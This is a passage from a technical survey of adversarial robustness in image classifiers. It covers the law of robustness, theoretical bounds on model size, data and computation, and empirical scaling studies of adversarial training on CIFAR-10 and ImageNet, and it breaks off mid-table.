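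The range from 200,000 to 3 million is closer to the law's 1 to 10 million than to the tens of thousands of parameters that counting equations would suggest. But the agreement is loose, because the jump came at less than a quarter of the lowest estimate of nd. If nd were a strict minimum, no network that small could have succeeded. Bubeck and Sellke answer that a network should count as fitting below the noise level only when its training error falls to a few percent, which probably takes more parameters than the jump did. The jump may also have more to do with adversarial training than with what the networks can express.

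The constants in the theorem are also far too loose for a numerical prediction. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) works them out explicitly. The number in front of √(nd/p) is at most 1/512 when c is 1, and logarithms reduce the bound further. For 200,000 parameters and 150 dimensions, the proven minimum for L is then at most about 0.013, not 6.7. This adds no constraint, because a function that outputs +1 for one image and −1 for another at a distance of 2 already has an L of at least 1. The theorem shows how the required size grows with n and d, but using nd as an actual parameter count is a guess.

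Bubeck and Sellke applied the same guess to ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs in many classes, with some 200,000 numbers in each image. They assumed an effective dimension a couple of orders of magnitude below 200,000 and concluded that a good robust model would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks being trained for robustness on ImageNet at the time had 100 million to a billion. They suggested that robust ImageNet models might not exist yet simply because nobody had built a large enough network.

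However, one study that Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates the effective dimension of ImageNet at about 40. With that figure, nd is 560 million, and the networks of 2021 were already about the right size. Bubeck and Sellke warn that such estimates may be too low for their purpose, since data packed into a small region behave as if they had more dimensions. Until someone settles which dimension to use, the law gives no reliable target for network size on ImageNet.

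### Avoiding the bound by not fitting the noise

The law applies only to models that fit their training data below the noise level, and a classifier can be robust without doing so. In the example of Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian clusters with 10,000 coordinates, suppose there are 60,000 training inputs and a random tenth of the labels are wrong. Then nd is 600 million, but Schmidt's averaging method tolerates a minority of wrong labels and produces a classifier with 10,000 weights that makes practically no mistakes under attack. It also classifies the mislabelled training inputs correctly, which counts as error on the training set, so its training error stays above the noise level and the law does not apply.

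Bubeck and Sellke recognised this and suggested early stopping, which means ending training once the error reaches the noise level. They cite experiments by Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), who found that adversarial training often keeps improving results on the training set after robust accuracy on new images has started to fall, and that stopping earlier gives a more robust network.

The theorem would fail without noise, because the model might be able to express a smooth function that is right everywhere. Bubeck and Sellke suspect that some version of the law holds anyway, but proving it would require analysing how training algorithms behave, not only what a model can express. The noise in real datasets is usually modest. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. Still, the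 law is relevant to common practice, since developers often train networks until they fit nearly every training example, including the mislabelled ones.

### Smoothness on the training data and accuracy under attack

A smooth fit to the training data does not guarantee robust accuracy on new data, as the model built from bumps shows. Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between the two a "fantastic open problem". More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, proved one connection. If a model's squared error on its training data is R, and an attack within the budget ε can change its output by at most Lε, then its training error under attack is at most (√R + Lε)². On new data, its error cannot be lower than the noise level σ², because nobody can predict the noise. The robust generalisation gap, measured here in squared error, is therefore at least

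$$\sigma^2-\big(\sqrt{R}+L\varepsilon\big)^2$$

If a tenth of the labels are wrong, σ² is 0.36. Suppose training brings R down to 0.09 and the model is smooth enough that no allowed attack changes its output by more than 0.1. Its error under attack is then at most 0.16 on the training data but at least 0.36 on new data. This guaranteed gap is larger for smoother models, because attacks change their outputs less on all the training examples, including those whose wrong labels they have memorised.

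More and colleagues derived lower bounds on L from this gap. The bounds depend on the number of examples, the dimension and, for models with a small error, the attacker's budget. They would depend on the number of parameters only with a further assumption such as isoperimetry, so this work does not show that small models must have low robust accuracy.

Another obstacle is that the law uses Euclidean distance, while most experiments on images limit the change to each pixel. Moving all 784 pixels of an MNIST image by 0.3 gives a Euclidean distance of 8.4, the same as turning 70 pixels from black to white. A function can therefore be fairly smooth in the Euclidean sense and still be vulnerable to small changes spread over every pixel. Bubeck and Sellke believe that a similar law holds for pixel-wise limits, since their proof works for any distance for which isoperimetry holds.

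The Lipschitz constant L is also a strict measure, because it is the steepest slope anywhere, including far from any real input. A classifier's score can change abruptly in the empty space between two classes and the classifier can still be robust. Multiplying all its scores by 100 also multiplies L by 100 but doesn't change its answers.

von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, avoided both problems by using the average distance from an input to the nearest point where the classifier's answer changes. They proved that, under isoperimetry and some technical conditions, a classifier that fits noisy labels can have an average distance of at most about √(p/(nd)). With about as many parameters as examples, the answer therefore changes within about 1/√d of a typical input, and a larger distance that doesn't shrink with d again takes about nd parameters.

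They also trained networks of different widths on MNIST and CIFAR-10 until each classified at least 99% of its training images correctly, then attacked the images with increasingly large perturbations to estimate this distance. The distance increased with width and then levelled off. The fully connected networks classified only about half of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, so the experiment provides little evidence about good classifiers, but it supports the link between size and distance for networks that fit nearly all their training data.

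### Data without isoperimetry

Nobody knows how closely real images satisfy isoperimetry. Peter showed that the law still holds under several weaker assumptions. These include distributions on which smooth functions deviate further from their averages, and inputs that depend on one another, such as successive states of a random process.

Wu and colleagues dropped the assumption and required only that the inputs lie within a bounded region. For any such distribution and any way of measuring distance, they proved that L is at least about √(n/p). This bound lacks the factor d, so it would allow a smooth fit with about n parameters. They suggest that moderately large models may therefore be enough in practice, and mention that a model with a million parameters can robustly fit the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10. That is 20 parameters per image, which the original law would also allow if the effective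 dimension were 20, so the example doesn't show which bound describes real images. A weaker lower bound also doesn't prove that n parameters are enough. They present their result as support for the earlier conjecture about two-layer networks, but that conjecture counts neurons, each with about d weights, so its bound is stronger by a factor of √d.

Wu and colleagues' other theorem shows that, for models of any size, L must be at least about n^(1/d), again leaving out constants. As a bounded region fills up with examples, some inputs with different labels end up close together, and a function that fits them all has to be steep. For MNIST, the bound is 2.1 with 15 dimensions and 1.1 with 150, so it matters only when the number of examples is exponentially large in the dimension.

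They call this a curse of big data and suggest that reducing the training set may sometimes improve robustness. But the difficulty again comes from fitting noisy labels, so a model that ignores the noise does not face it. Carmon's and Uesato's teams gained robustness by adding relevant images. Wu and colleagues also proved that for some distributions, a learner restricted to smooth functions needs exponentially many examples to do well on new data, so a smaller training set can worsen performance.

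Having enough parameters does not ensure robustness either. Peter cites Bombari and colleagues (2023), who studied two simplified kinds of neural network. The first, which trains only the last layer on top of random features, stays fragile at any size. The second becomes robust once it has about nd parameters, as the law would suggest.

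## Tasks with a simple accurate rule and only complicated robust ones

The law of robustness applies to models that fit noisy training labels. It doesn't settle how large a classifier must be to answer correctly on new inputs under attack, and for photographs there is some reason to hope that a modest size is enough. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes lie in four image datasets. Their distance between two images is the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with budget ε can make images from two classes meet only if they are at most 2ε apart, and in all four datasets even the closest pair is further apart than that:

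| Dataset | Usual budget ε | Smallest distance between classes | Distance divided by ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet (nine classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

The figures leave out a handful of very noisy images and images that appear twice with different labels.

If all possible images are this far apart, a classifier that assigns each image the class of the nearest picture is both accurate and robust. A CIFAR-10 cat that an attacker has changed by 0.031 is still within 0.031 of a cat picture and at least 0.181 from any picture of something else. Yang and colleagues concluded that accuracy and robustness don't inherently conflict in these tasks, and attributed the apparent conflict to current training methods.

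However, this classifier needs a list of every possible cat picture. If it has only the training images to compare with, a new cat may be closer to a stored dog than to any stored cat. Yang and colleagues also trained standard networks that had access to the test images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy on those images was 99.99%, compared with 41.75% for the same architecture and training method without them. A network of ordinary size can therefore be robust on a finite list of test images, but a useful classifier also has to handle new pictures.

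### A robust classifier may exist and still be too large

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, agreed that a gap between the classes guarantees a robust classifier, and asked how large a neural network has to be to compute it. They proved bounds for ReLU networks, where N is the number of training examples and d the number of input dimensions:

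| Goal | Parameters that are enough | Parameters needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Robust fit to N training examples | about Nd | about √(Nd) |
| Low robust error on new inputs, classes a fixed distance apart | exponential in d | exponential in d |
| The same, and a flat boundary separates the classes | exponential in d | exponential in d |
| Low robust error on new inputs, data on a k-dimensional surface | exponential in k, up to a factor of log d in the exponent | exponential in k |

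For CIFAR-10, Nd is about 150 million, a number of parameters that developers can easily train. New inputs are harder to handle. If all we know about the classes is that they are separated, even clean accuracy on new inputs can require exponentially many parameters, so the second row is not evidence that robustness in particular requires more of them.

When a flat boundary separates the classes, a linear classifier with about d weights, where d is the input dimension, makes no mistakes on clean inputs. A fast algorithm can learn a nearly perfect one from a number of examples proportional to d. Li and colleagues constructed such tasks in which every network whose size is less than exponential in d has a robust error above a fixed constant, even if the attacker's budget is a tiny fraction of the distance between the classes.

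### A lookup table behind a fragile clue

The exponential comes from the kind of lookup table Prach and Lampert used to show that robustness can require exponentially many examples. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, had earlier used almost the same task to separate the size of a robust classifier from the data and computing time needed to learn one. With three random bits, the table has eight entries. The classifier's input is the label, 0 or 1, multiplied by 0.1 and followed by the bits. If the table gives the bits 101 the label 1, the input is (0.1, 1, 0, 1).

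An attacker with a budget of 0.1 can turn this into (0, 1, 0, 1), and then the label can be found only by using the table. With 30 bits instead of three, the table has more than a billion entries. If the entries are arbitrary, the table can't be compressed, and a network needs about 34 million 32-bit parameters to store it. Each additional input bit doubles that number, while the fragile rule still uses only the first number of the input.

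How large a robust model must be depends on what is in the table. Suppose the label is 1 when an odd number of the 30 bits are ones. No linear classifier can compute this from the bits, but a ReLU network with a few thousand parameters can round the bits, count the ones and give the right answer under any allowed attack.

Nakkiran's other example shows why accuracy and robustness can seem to conflict. Each coordinate is +1 or −1, as in the second model of Schmidt and colleagues, and here it matches the label 51% of the time. The attacker may move every coordinate by 0.5. A classifier that reads one coordinate is right 51% of the time, with or without an attack. One that adds up three coordinates is right 51.5% of the time on clean inputs but only 13.3% under attack, because the attacker can shift the total by 1.5, which changes the answer unless all three coordinates match the label. With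 10,001 coordinates, clean accuracy is 97.7% and robust accuracy is practically zero. Rounding the coordinates first undoes the attack here too, so the trade-off comes from limiting the classifier to linear rules, not from the task.

### The proof through VC dimension

Li and colleagues placed a similar table on a grid. Each of the first d−1 coordinates takes one of K evenly spaced values, which gives K^(d−1) grid points. Each point has an arbitrary label, and its last coordinate is slightly above ½ for one label and slightly below ½ for the other. A flat boundary where the last coordinate equals ½ separates the classes perfectly. Two points with different labels are far apart, because they differ in at least one of the other coordinates, but both lie extremely close to the boundary. The attacker can move the last coordinate of each point to exactly ½, so a robust classifier has to encode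 the label of every grid point.

The rest of the proof uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of points for which the family can produce every possible labelling. Straight lines on a page can produce all eight labellings of three points that are not in a row. They cannot produce all sixteen labellings for any set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

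If networks of a given size can be robust for any labelling of the grid, they can produce every labelling of its K^(d−1) points, and their VC dimension is therefore at least K^(d−1). The VC dimension of ReLU networks with P parameters grows no faster than about P², so P must be at least about K^((d−1)/2). Different labellings might need different network layouts, so Li and colleagues embedded all the layouts in one larger network, which weakens the bound to K^((d−1)/6). Even if the networks can mislabel a tenth of the points, their VC dimension must be at least 5% of the number of grid points, so small networks are still not enough.

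Leaving out constants, this bound is only 32 parameters with K = 2 and 31 dimensions. With CIFAR-10's number of dimensions and the gap that Yang and colleagues measured, it exceeds 10^300 parameters.

### Newer bounds on fitting the training set robustly

Recent work has narrowed the range in the first row of Li's table. In *The Cost of Robustness*, Kim, Moon and Yun (2025) express the attacker's strength as a ratio ρ, the attacker's budget divided by half the smallest distance between examples with different labels. At ρ = 1, the attacker could move the closest two such examples to the same point.

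They proved that if ρ is below 1/(5N√d), robustness costs nothing extra, since about √N parameters are enough with or without it. But for a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, this means a ratio below one in ten million, and the usual budget gives a ratio of about 0.29. For stronger attackers, their upper bound rises until it reaches about Nd²ρ⁴. (Li's figure of Nd is lower for strong attackers partly because it counts only weights that are not zero.)

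Kim and colleagues also proved that the first layer needs at least about ρ²d neurons if there are more examples than dimensions. For example, suppose the origin has one label, the points (1,0,0), (0,1,0) and (0,0,1) have the other, and the first layer has a single neuron that computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃. The later layers receive only this sum. If ρ is above 0.58, the attacker can move the origin and (1,0,0) to two points where the sum is equal, so the network gives both the same label, however large its later layers are.

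For attacks that limit the change to each pixel, the first layer must be as wide as the input once the ratio ρ exceeds ½. SVHN has a ratio of about 0.66 and 3,072 numbers per image, so some dataset with these figures needs a first layer of 3,072 neurons, with 9.4 million weights. Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) proved in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* that a width growing only with the logarithm of N can be enough, but Kim and colleagues point out that the construction works only for ratios up to 1/√d, which is 0.018 for images of this size.

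These bounds concern training examples, but they can also affect accuracy on new inputs. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) shows that when robust fitting is much harder than ordinary fitting, robust accuracy on new inputs has an upper limit that may be low.

### When the learner has to leave its class

Complexity can also refer to the set of classifiers a learner may choose from. In ordinary learning, a learner needs no classifiers outside a class with finite VC dimension, because it can pick the member with the fewest mistakes on a large enough sample. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) proved in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that choosing from within the class can fail under attack, even when its VC dimension is 1.

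A small version of their construction has 30 inputs, all with the correct label +1. Every classifier in the class outputs +1 except at ten faulty spots, where it outputs −1. The attacker can reach each of these spots by perturbing a different input. The class contains a classifier for every choice of ten inputs, and no two classifiers share a faulty spot.

Now suppose that only 20 of the 30 inputs ever occur. The classifier whose faults all lie near the other ten inputs is perfectly robust. But a learner that has seen ten examples can't determine which of the remaining inputs occur. Whichever classifier it picks will have, on average, at least five faults near inputs that occur, and so a robust error of at least 25%. More examples would solve this version of the problem, but the full proof puts larger and larger versions into one class, so no fixed number of examples is always enough.

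Montasser and colleagues also proved that a learner can always succeed if it may output a classifier from outside the class. Their learner trains classifiers on small subsets of the data, focusing each round on attacked inputs that earlier classifiers got wrong, and takes a majority vote. In the small version, three classifiers are enough. No two of them are wrong at the same spot, so their vote is +1 everywhere, which is a rule outside the class but simpler than any rule in it.

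In general, their method may need a number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. Later work suggests that natural problems are easier. *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) gives conditions under which a learner can stay inside the class, which its authors believe most natural classes meet. *Simplifying Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Tolerance* (Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner, 2025) slightly relaxes the problem by comparing the learner with classifiers that face a somewhat stronger attacker. The number of examples then grows only linearly with the VC dimension, and the learner's output stays close to a member of the class.

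### Small robust classifiers that nobody can find

Training may fail to find a robust classifier even when a small one exists and there is enough data to identify it. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, showed that if a finite set of candidates contains a robust classifier, the number of examples needed to identify one grows only with the logarithm of the size of the set. A few examples are enough to rule out each bad candidate, but checking 2^d candidates takes time exponential in d.

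They then built a task with no known shortcut. The inputs look like a Gaussian cloud on any easy measurement, but the two classes form well-separated patterns in a few hidden directions. A linear classifier can learn the task, but not robustly. Learning it robustly takes exponentially many steps for any algorithm that uses the data only through averages, which includes gradient descent and most other common methods.

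Bubeck, Lee and colleagues based a similar result on cryptography in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018). A pseudo-random generator stretches a short random string into a longer one that no efficient program can distinguish from true randomness. Inputs in one class are a 0 followed by the generator's output, and inputs in the other are a 1 followed by random bits. A classifier can read the label from the first bit unless an attacker sets that bit to 0. It must then recognise the generator's output, which is infeasible without a secret key. A short program that contains the key can do this, but finding the key through training is infeasible.

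Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan noticed in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019) that this program is efficient only if the attacker changes a small, fixed number of bits. They used an error-correcting code to build tasks with an efficient classifier that tolerates changes to an eighth of all bits but is infeasible to learn. They also built tasks where robust classifiers exist but all take infeasibly long to run.

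They then proved a converse that makes such tasks look unlikely in practice. Any task that has an efficient robust classifier but is infeasible to learn can be turned into a one-way function, the basic building block of cryptography. They remark that it would be very surprising to get one from photographs. However, they count a task as infeasible to learn only if a single efficient attacker can reduce every learned classifier to guessing. Their argument therefore doesn't apply to a task where feasible training reaches 70% robust accuracy but never 95%.

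Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, give a positive result for Gaussian data too. They consider all two-class rules for which the probability that an input lies within a distance r of the boundary is at most Kr. The standard algorithm for learning such rules fits a polynomial to the labels. The rule it produces is accurate, but may fall outside this set of rules and be fragile.

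Computing how much an attack can change a polynomial's value is intractable in general. Lange and colleagues avoided this computation by adding a variable to the polynomial that represents the size of the attack. They required that moving the input never change the polynomial's value faster than increasing this variable does. The added variable then gives guaranteed limits on how much an attacker can change the value, and the algorithm keeps those limits tight while it fits the labels.

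When the attack is weak enough, the algorithm's running time matches the best known bound for learning without robustness, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. This result applies to balls, convex sets and combinations of flat boundaries. The algorithm is too slow to run on images, since even getting within 0.1 of the best possible error takes on the order of d^100 steps when K is 1. But the same is true of the non-robust version, so robustness adds little to the running time in this setting.

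### Natural tasks, complexity and generality

Li and colleagues conjecture that real networks have low robust accuracy because of their limited size rather than their training algorithms. Their theorem is weak evidence for this. If natural images resembled the grid with arbitrary labels, a robust classifier would need more than 10^300 parameters, and people could not recognise slightly altered photographs, which they do easily.

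The bound for data on a k-dimensional surface is more realistic, but it is of little use for actual datasets. For MNIST, with an intrinsic dimension of about 10 and the gap between classes that Yang measured, the lower bound is less than one parameter, ignoring constants. The bound also assumes only that the classes are separated, so it doesn't show that clean accuracy would take fewer parameters.

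Experiments also suggest that size was not the main obstacle on small image datasets. Prach and Lampert's networks could fit all of CIFAR-10 robustly and still did poorly on new images. Yang and colleagues improved robust accuracy on SVHN from 54.4% to 62.4% without extra parameters or data, by adding dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training. These scores come from a ten-step PGD attack, so they may be somewhat too high.

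A complicated boundary doesn't always require a more flexible family of classifiers, either. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) gives an example, a two-class problem on which three networks learned boundaries too simple to be robust. Nearest-neighbour classification, which only stores the training examples, was much more robust.

"More complex" does not mean "more general" in any of these proofs. Nakkiran's classifier needs a bigger table, but that table is useless for any other task. Its entries are arbitrary, so knowledge of other subjects wouldn't help fill it in. In the cryptographic tasks, the missing information is a secret key. In Montasser's construction, the robust predictor outside the class can be the rule that always answers +1.

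Nakkiran's example suggests one way robustness could require a more general model. Once an attacker has removed the fragile clue, he writes, a classifier has to "in some sense actually solve the problem". How much that takes depends on the problem. For a filter that separates fraudulent from honest business offers, the fragile clue might be a particular phrase, and solving the problem might take broad knowledge of how people do business. The theorems neither establish nor exclude this, because they use an arbitrary table in place of a meaningful task.

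Teaching a classifier more than its task requires can also make it less robust. *Robustness from Simple Classifiers* (2020) compared image models trained to distinguish different numbers of classes, then tested all of them on the same two-class task. Learning more classes slightly improved accuracy on that task with standard training, but lowered robust accuracy with adversarial training.

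## Image classifiers: what more parameters, data and compute have bought

The theorems don't establish what resources robust image classification requires, because photographs are not arbitrary lookup tables. Researchers have studied this by training hundreds of networks on the same few image collections, varying network size, the number of training images and the amount of computation. Nearly all of them used adversarial training, so their results show what that method requires.

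### A formula for the loss under attack

Bartoldson and colleagues carried out 238 training runs on CIFAR-10. They used WideResNets, a standard family of image networks, in eight sizes from 6 million to 316 million parameters. Each run used between 5 million and 100 million images made by image generators, and the network saw almost every image only once.

They also varied the quality of the images, mainly by changing how many steps a generator took to produce each one. They measured quality by Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is 0 when the two match perfectly. The worst of their seven sets had an FID of 35.54 and the best 1.65.

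They then fitted a formula for the loss L on attacked test images, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images:

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

The loss combines errors on clean images with a penalty for changing the output under attack. Each term has a separate meaning:

- A/N^α is the loss due to limited size. The fit gave A = 6.69 and α = 0.24, so doubling the parameters shrinks this term by about 15%.
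- B′/D^β is the loss due to limited data. With β = 0.23, doubling the images also shrinks it by about 15%.
- E′ is the loss that remains however large N and D become.

Image quality enters through the last two terms:

$$B' = 9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}, \qquad E' = 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

Worse images raise the floor E′. They also lower B′, because there is less to gain from having more of them.

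The team's best network had 366 million parameters and trained on 500 million images, some of them repeats. If all of those images were as good as the best generator's, the three terms would be about 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. The team also fitted a straight line that converts loss into robust accuracy, and it turns this total into about 74%. The network actually scored 73.71% under AutoAttack and 93.68% on clean images. (The formula predicts accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, which is usually about a point higher.)

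Most of the remaining loss is in the floor, which more parameters and more images do not lower. According to the formula, ten times as much computation, split equally between parameters and images, would add only about 2.4 points to the best network's accuracy, while perfect images would add about 4 points without a longer training run.

### Smaller networks, more images

The formula also shows how to divide a fixed amount of computation between model size (N) and data (D). Training takes about 7,822 × N × D operations, compared with about 6 × N × D for a language model. The constant is larger because an image network applies each parameter at many places in the picture and adversarial training attacks every image before training on it. With good images and a budget of C operations, the best N grows roughly as C^0.48 and the best D as C^0.52, so size and data should grow at similar rates.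 With the worst images, a simpler analysis gave exponents of 0.73 for size and 0.27 for data.

Earlier teams had used networks that were too large for their data. A network with 267 million parameters held the previous record among ordinary WideResNets, at 70.69%. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same amount of computation to train a network of 79 million parameters on more images, and it reached 71.59%. They also calculated that a network half the best size for a given compute budget needs only about 10% more computation to reach the same loss.

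More images can make up for having fewer parameters only up to a point. Even with unlimited perfect images, the formula predicts at most about 78% for a network of 6 million parameters, compared with 85% for one of 316 million. The true limit for small networks is probably lower, because those trained on many good images did worse than the formula predicts, and the team left those runs out of the fit. Within this family of networks, more parameters help only if there are enough images to go with them.

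Other designs can do more with fewer parameters. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, trained vision transformers, which cut an image into patches and learn how the patches relate. Their smaller transformer reached 71.31% on CIFAR-10, slightly more than a WideResNet three times its size. They then compared two ways of improving it:

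| Transformer | Passes of 50,000 images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 2,000 | 94.35% | 71.31% |
| Larger | 2,000 | 94.75% | 72.17% |
| Smaller | 6,000 | 94.92% | 72.52% |
| Larger | 10,000 | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The larger transformer trains at about a third of the speed, so the second and third rows took similar computing time. The smaller model that trained for longer did slightly better.

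Another of their experiments isolates the effect of data. They kept the smaller transformer and the length of training fixed and changed only the share of generated images. The model scored 56.9% against a 40-step PGD attack when trained on the original CIFAR-10 images alone, and 73.8% when nine tenths of the images were generated. This 17-point gain required no extra parameters and no images from outside the ten classes, so it supports the claim about data but not the one about generality.

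Extra images can also make up for a smaller network on CIFAR-100, which has as many pictures as CIFAR-10 but divides them into 100 classes. The RobustBench leaderboard lists an 18-layer network trained with a million synthetic images at 28.88% robust accuracy, and a much wider 34-layer network trained without any at 28.86%. The two teams also used different training methods, so the comparison is only approximate.

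### When computation grows and data do not

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found a smaller return on computation. They trained 320 networks on CIFAR-10, with 36 to 266 million parameters, and varied the loss, the strength of the training attack and the length of training. Some runs added a million synthetic images. For each level of computation, they took the best AutoAttack score and fitted a curve:

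$$\text{robust accuracy} \;\propto\; (\text{operations})^{0.01}$$

With this exponent, ten times the computation multiplies accuracy by 1.023, which would raise an accuracy of 60% to 61.4%. The gain is small, but its exact size is uncertain because the exponent is rounded and the scores scatter widely around the curve.

Their experiment used far fewer images than Bartoldson's. Much of the additional computation went into larger networks, stronger attacks and repeated passes over the same images. They observed that networks trained with synthetic images gained more from additional computation, and that network size mattered more when those images were available. The two studies are therefore fairly consistent.

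They also tried to reproduce a published network that had scored 63.58%. Using the same design, data and training method as far as they could determine, they got 59.92%. Small details of training thus lowered the score by more than the curve suggests a tenfold increase in computation would raise it, so comparing the sizes of networks from different papers is risky.

### A plateau near 90%

Bartoldson's formula levels off at a robust accuracy of about 90% with perfect images and unlimited parameters, data and computation. With images as good as the best generated for the study, the limit is about 84%. The study's second formula, fitted to the same kind of runs, puts the limit for perfect images nearer 87%.

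Getting close to 90% would take about 10^30 operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024. By the first formula, the best use of those operations would be to train a network with a few trillion parameters on tens of trillions of images. The best actual run used a little over 10^21 operations, so this estimate extrapolates by nine orders of magnitude. It also doesn't account for better training methods. Still, it suggests that enlarging the current approach will not be enough to reach human performance on these ten classes.

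To find out why accuracy might plateau below 100%, the team examined the 2,629 test images that their best network misclassified under AutoAttack. Three team members classified the attacked versions and then the originals. On average, they classified about 64% of the attacked images correctly, and their accuracy was about 25 percentage points higher on the originals. Assuming they would classify all the other attacked test images correctly, their accuracy on the whole set would be 90.46%, close to the formula's plateau.

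Part of the missing tenth comes from images that were already hard to recognise, since people also misclassified about a ninth of these originals. In a stricter count of images that the attack had spoiled, the team treated an image as valid if one person labelled it correctly with high confidence, or if at least two of four judges (three people and the AI model GPT-4) were right. This left 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. In 39% of those, the attack had misled most of the people into the same wrong answer as the network, for example by making a horse look like a dog. The others were too unclear to classify.

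Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49% and the estimate for people rises to 96.46%. Invalid images may therefore explain why scores cannot reach 100%, but they do not explain most of the network's current failures. The human figures do not measure human robustness, because the attacks targeted the network, not the three people.

### The record since 2024

The 75.28% entry at the top of Bunzel's July 2026 survey has the same design as Bartoldson's best network. The gain of about 1.6 points comes from MeanSparse, a method applied after training that suppresses small variations in a network's internal features. Networks treated with MeanSparse also lead the other three rankings in the survey, which covers 186 models in all:

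| Dataset and budget | Models | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of that model | Average clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 20 | 87.28% | 95.51% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 8.5 points |

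For about half of the comparisons in the last column, Bunzel found no published standard score for the exact design and used a related one. If only exact matches count, the average losses range from 4.0 to 14.0 points. The loss has become smaller for the best models. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models average 93.65% clean accuracy, compared with 87.49% for all 98, though the best standard model of any design reaches 99.5%.

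The best standard accuracy is only about 3 points lower on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, than on CIFAR-10, which has ten, but the best robust accuracy is 30 points lower. CIFAR-100 has a tenth as many original pictures of each class, which fits the claim that robustness takes more data. But its classes also resemble each other more closely, so the smaller number of pictures may not explain the whole difference.

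The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, and one later paper reports a higher CIFAR-10 score. In *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, Wang (2026) replaced the output layer of Bartoldson's network with one that measures how far an image's features lie from a typical example of each class. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%.

It is unclear whether this is a new record. The new layer also uses the network's initial predictions for the other images in the same batch, and its output can jump when one of those predictions changes. Standard gradient attacks work badly on such a system. Wang therefore attacked smoother stand-ins for it and also tried a gradient-free attack, but the score still comes from Wang's own tests, and an outside team might find a stronger attack. If the result holds, it came from a different output layer and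 brief retraining, with the rest of the network frozen.

The leading robustness scores may also be inflated. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigated whether large synthetic training sets raise scores by including images that closely resemble the test images. The possibility is worth taking seriously because the networks that Yang's team trained with access to the test images were almost perfectly robust on them. If close resemblance explains some of the gain from synthetic data, the networks would be less robust on new photographs than the leaderboard suggests.

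### Depth and the strength of the training attack

Network size mattered more for adversarial training than for standard training in at least one direct comparison. In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019), deepening an adversarially trained ImageNet network from 152 to 338 layers raised its robust accuracy by 2.4 points, while the same change added 0.5 points for a network trained only on clean images. Robustness continued to improve up to 638 layers, and the 638-layer network also classified 68.7% of clean images correctly, 6.1 points more than the 152-layer one.

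Xie and Yuille concluded that networks normally considered deep were still too shallow to fit attacked images. This is evidence for the claim about capacity, but all the networks used one kind of training. Huang, Lu and colleagues (2023) later noted in *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness* that most work had gone into training methods, and that few studies had examined network depth, width and layout.

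A larger network may also need a stronger attack during training. Debenedetti, Sehwag and Mittal (2022), in *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers*, trained transformers of three sizes on ImageNet. The largest beat the middle-sized one against ten steps of PGD but scored lower against AutoAttack, at 43.78%, so testing with PGD alone would have missed the weakness. When they retrained it with a two-step attack, its AutoAttack score rose to 47.60% and it overtook the middle-sized model. Without that retraining, they might have concluded that enlarging the network made it less robust.

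### A billion images for ImageNet

ImageNet, whose usual version has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, provides a test at much larger scale. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, made training on a billion images practical by dividing it into two stages. The first stage, which makes up most of the training, uses small images and weak attacks of one or two steps. The second is much shorter and uses full-sized images and three-step attacks. In a test on a medium-sized transformer, shrinking the images in the first stage cut that stage's computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by 2 points.

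Most images on the web have captions instead of class labels. The team therefore trained the image network to match each attacked picture with its caption, using a text network that was already trained and that they kept fixed. They tested transformers of three sizes under 20 steps of PGD with a budget of 4/255:

| Transformer | Largest image collection | Images seen in the first stage | Robust accuracy |
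|---|---|---|---|
| Base | ImageNet, 1.28 million | 256 million | 52.5% |
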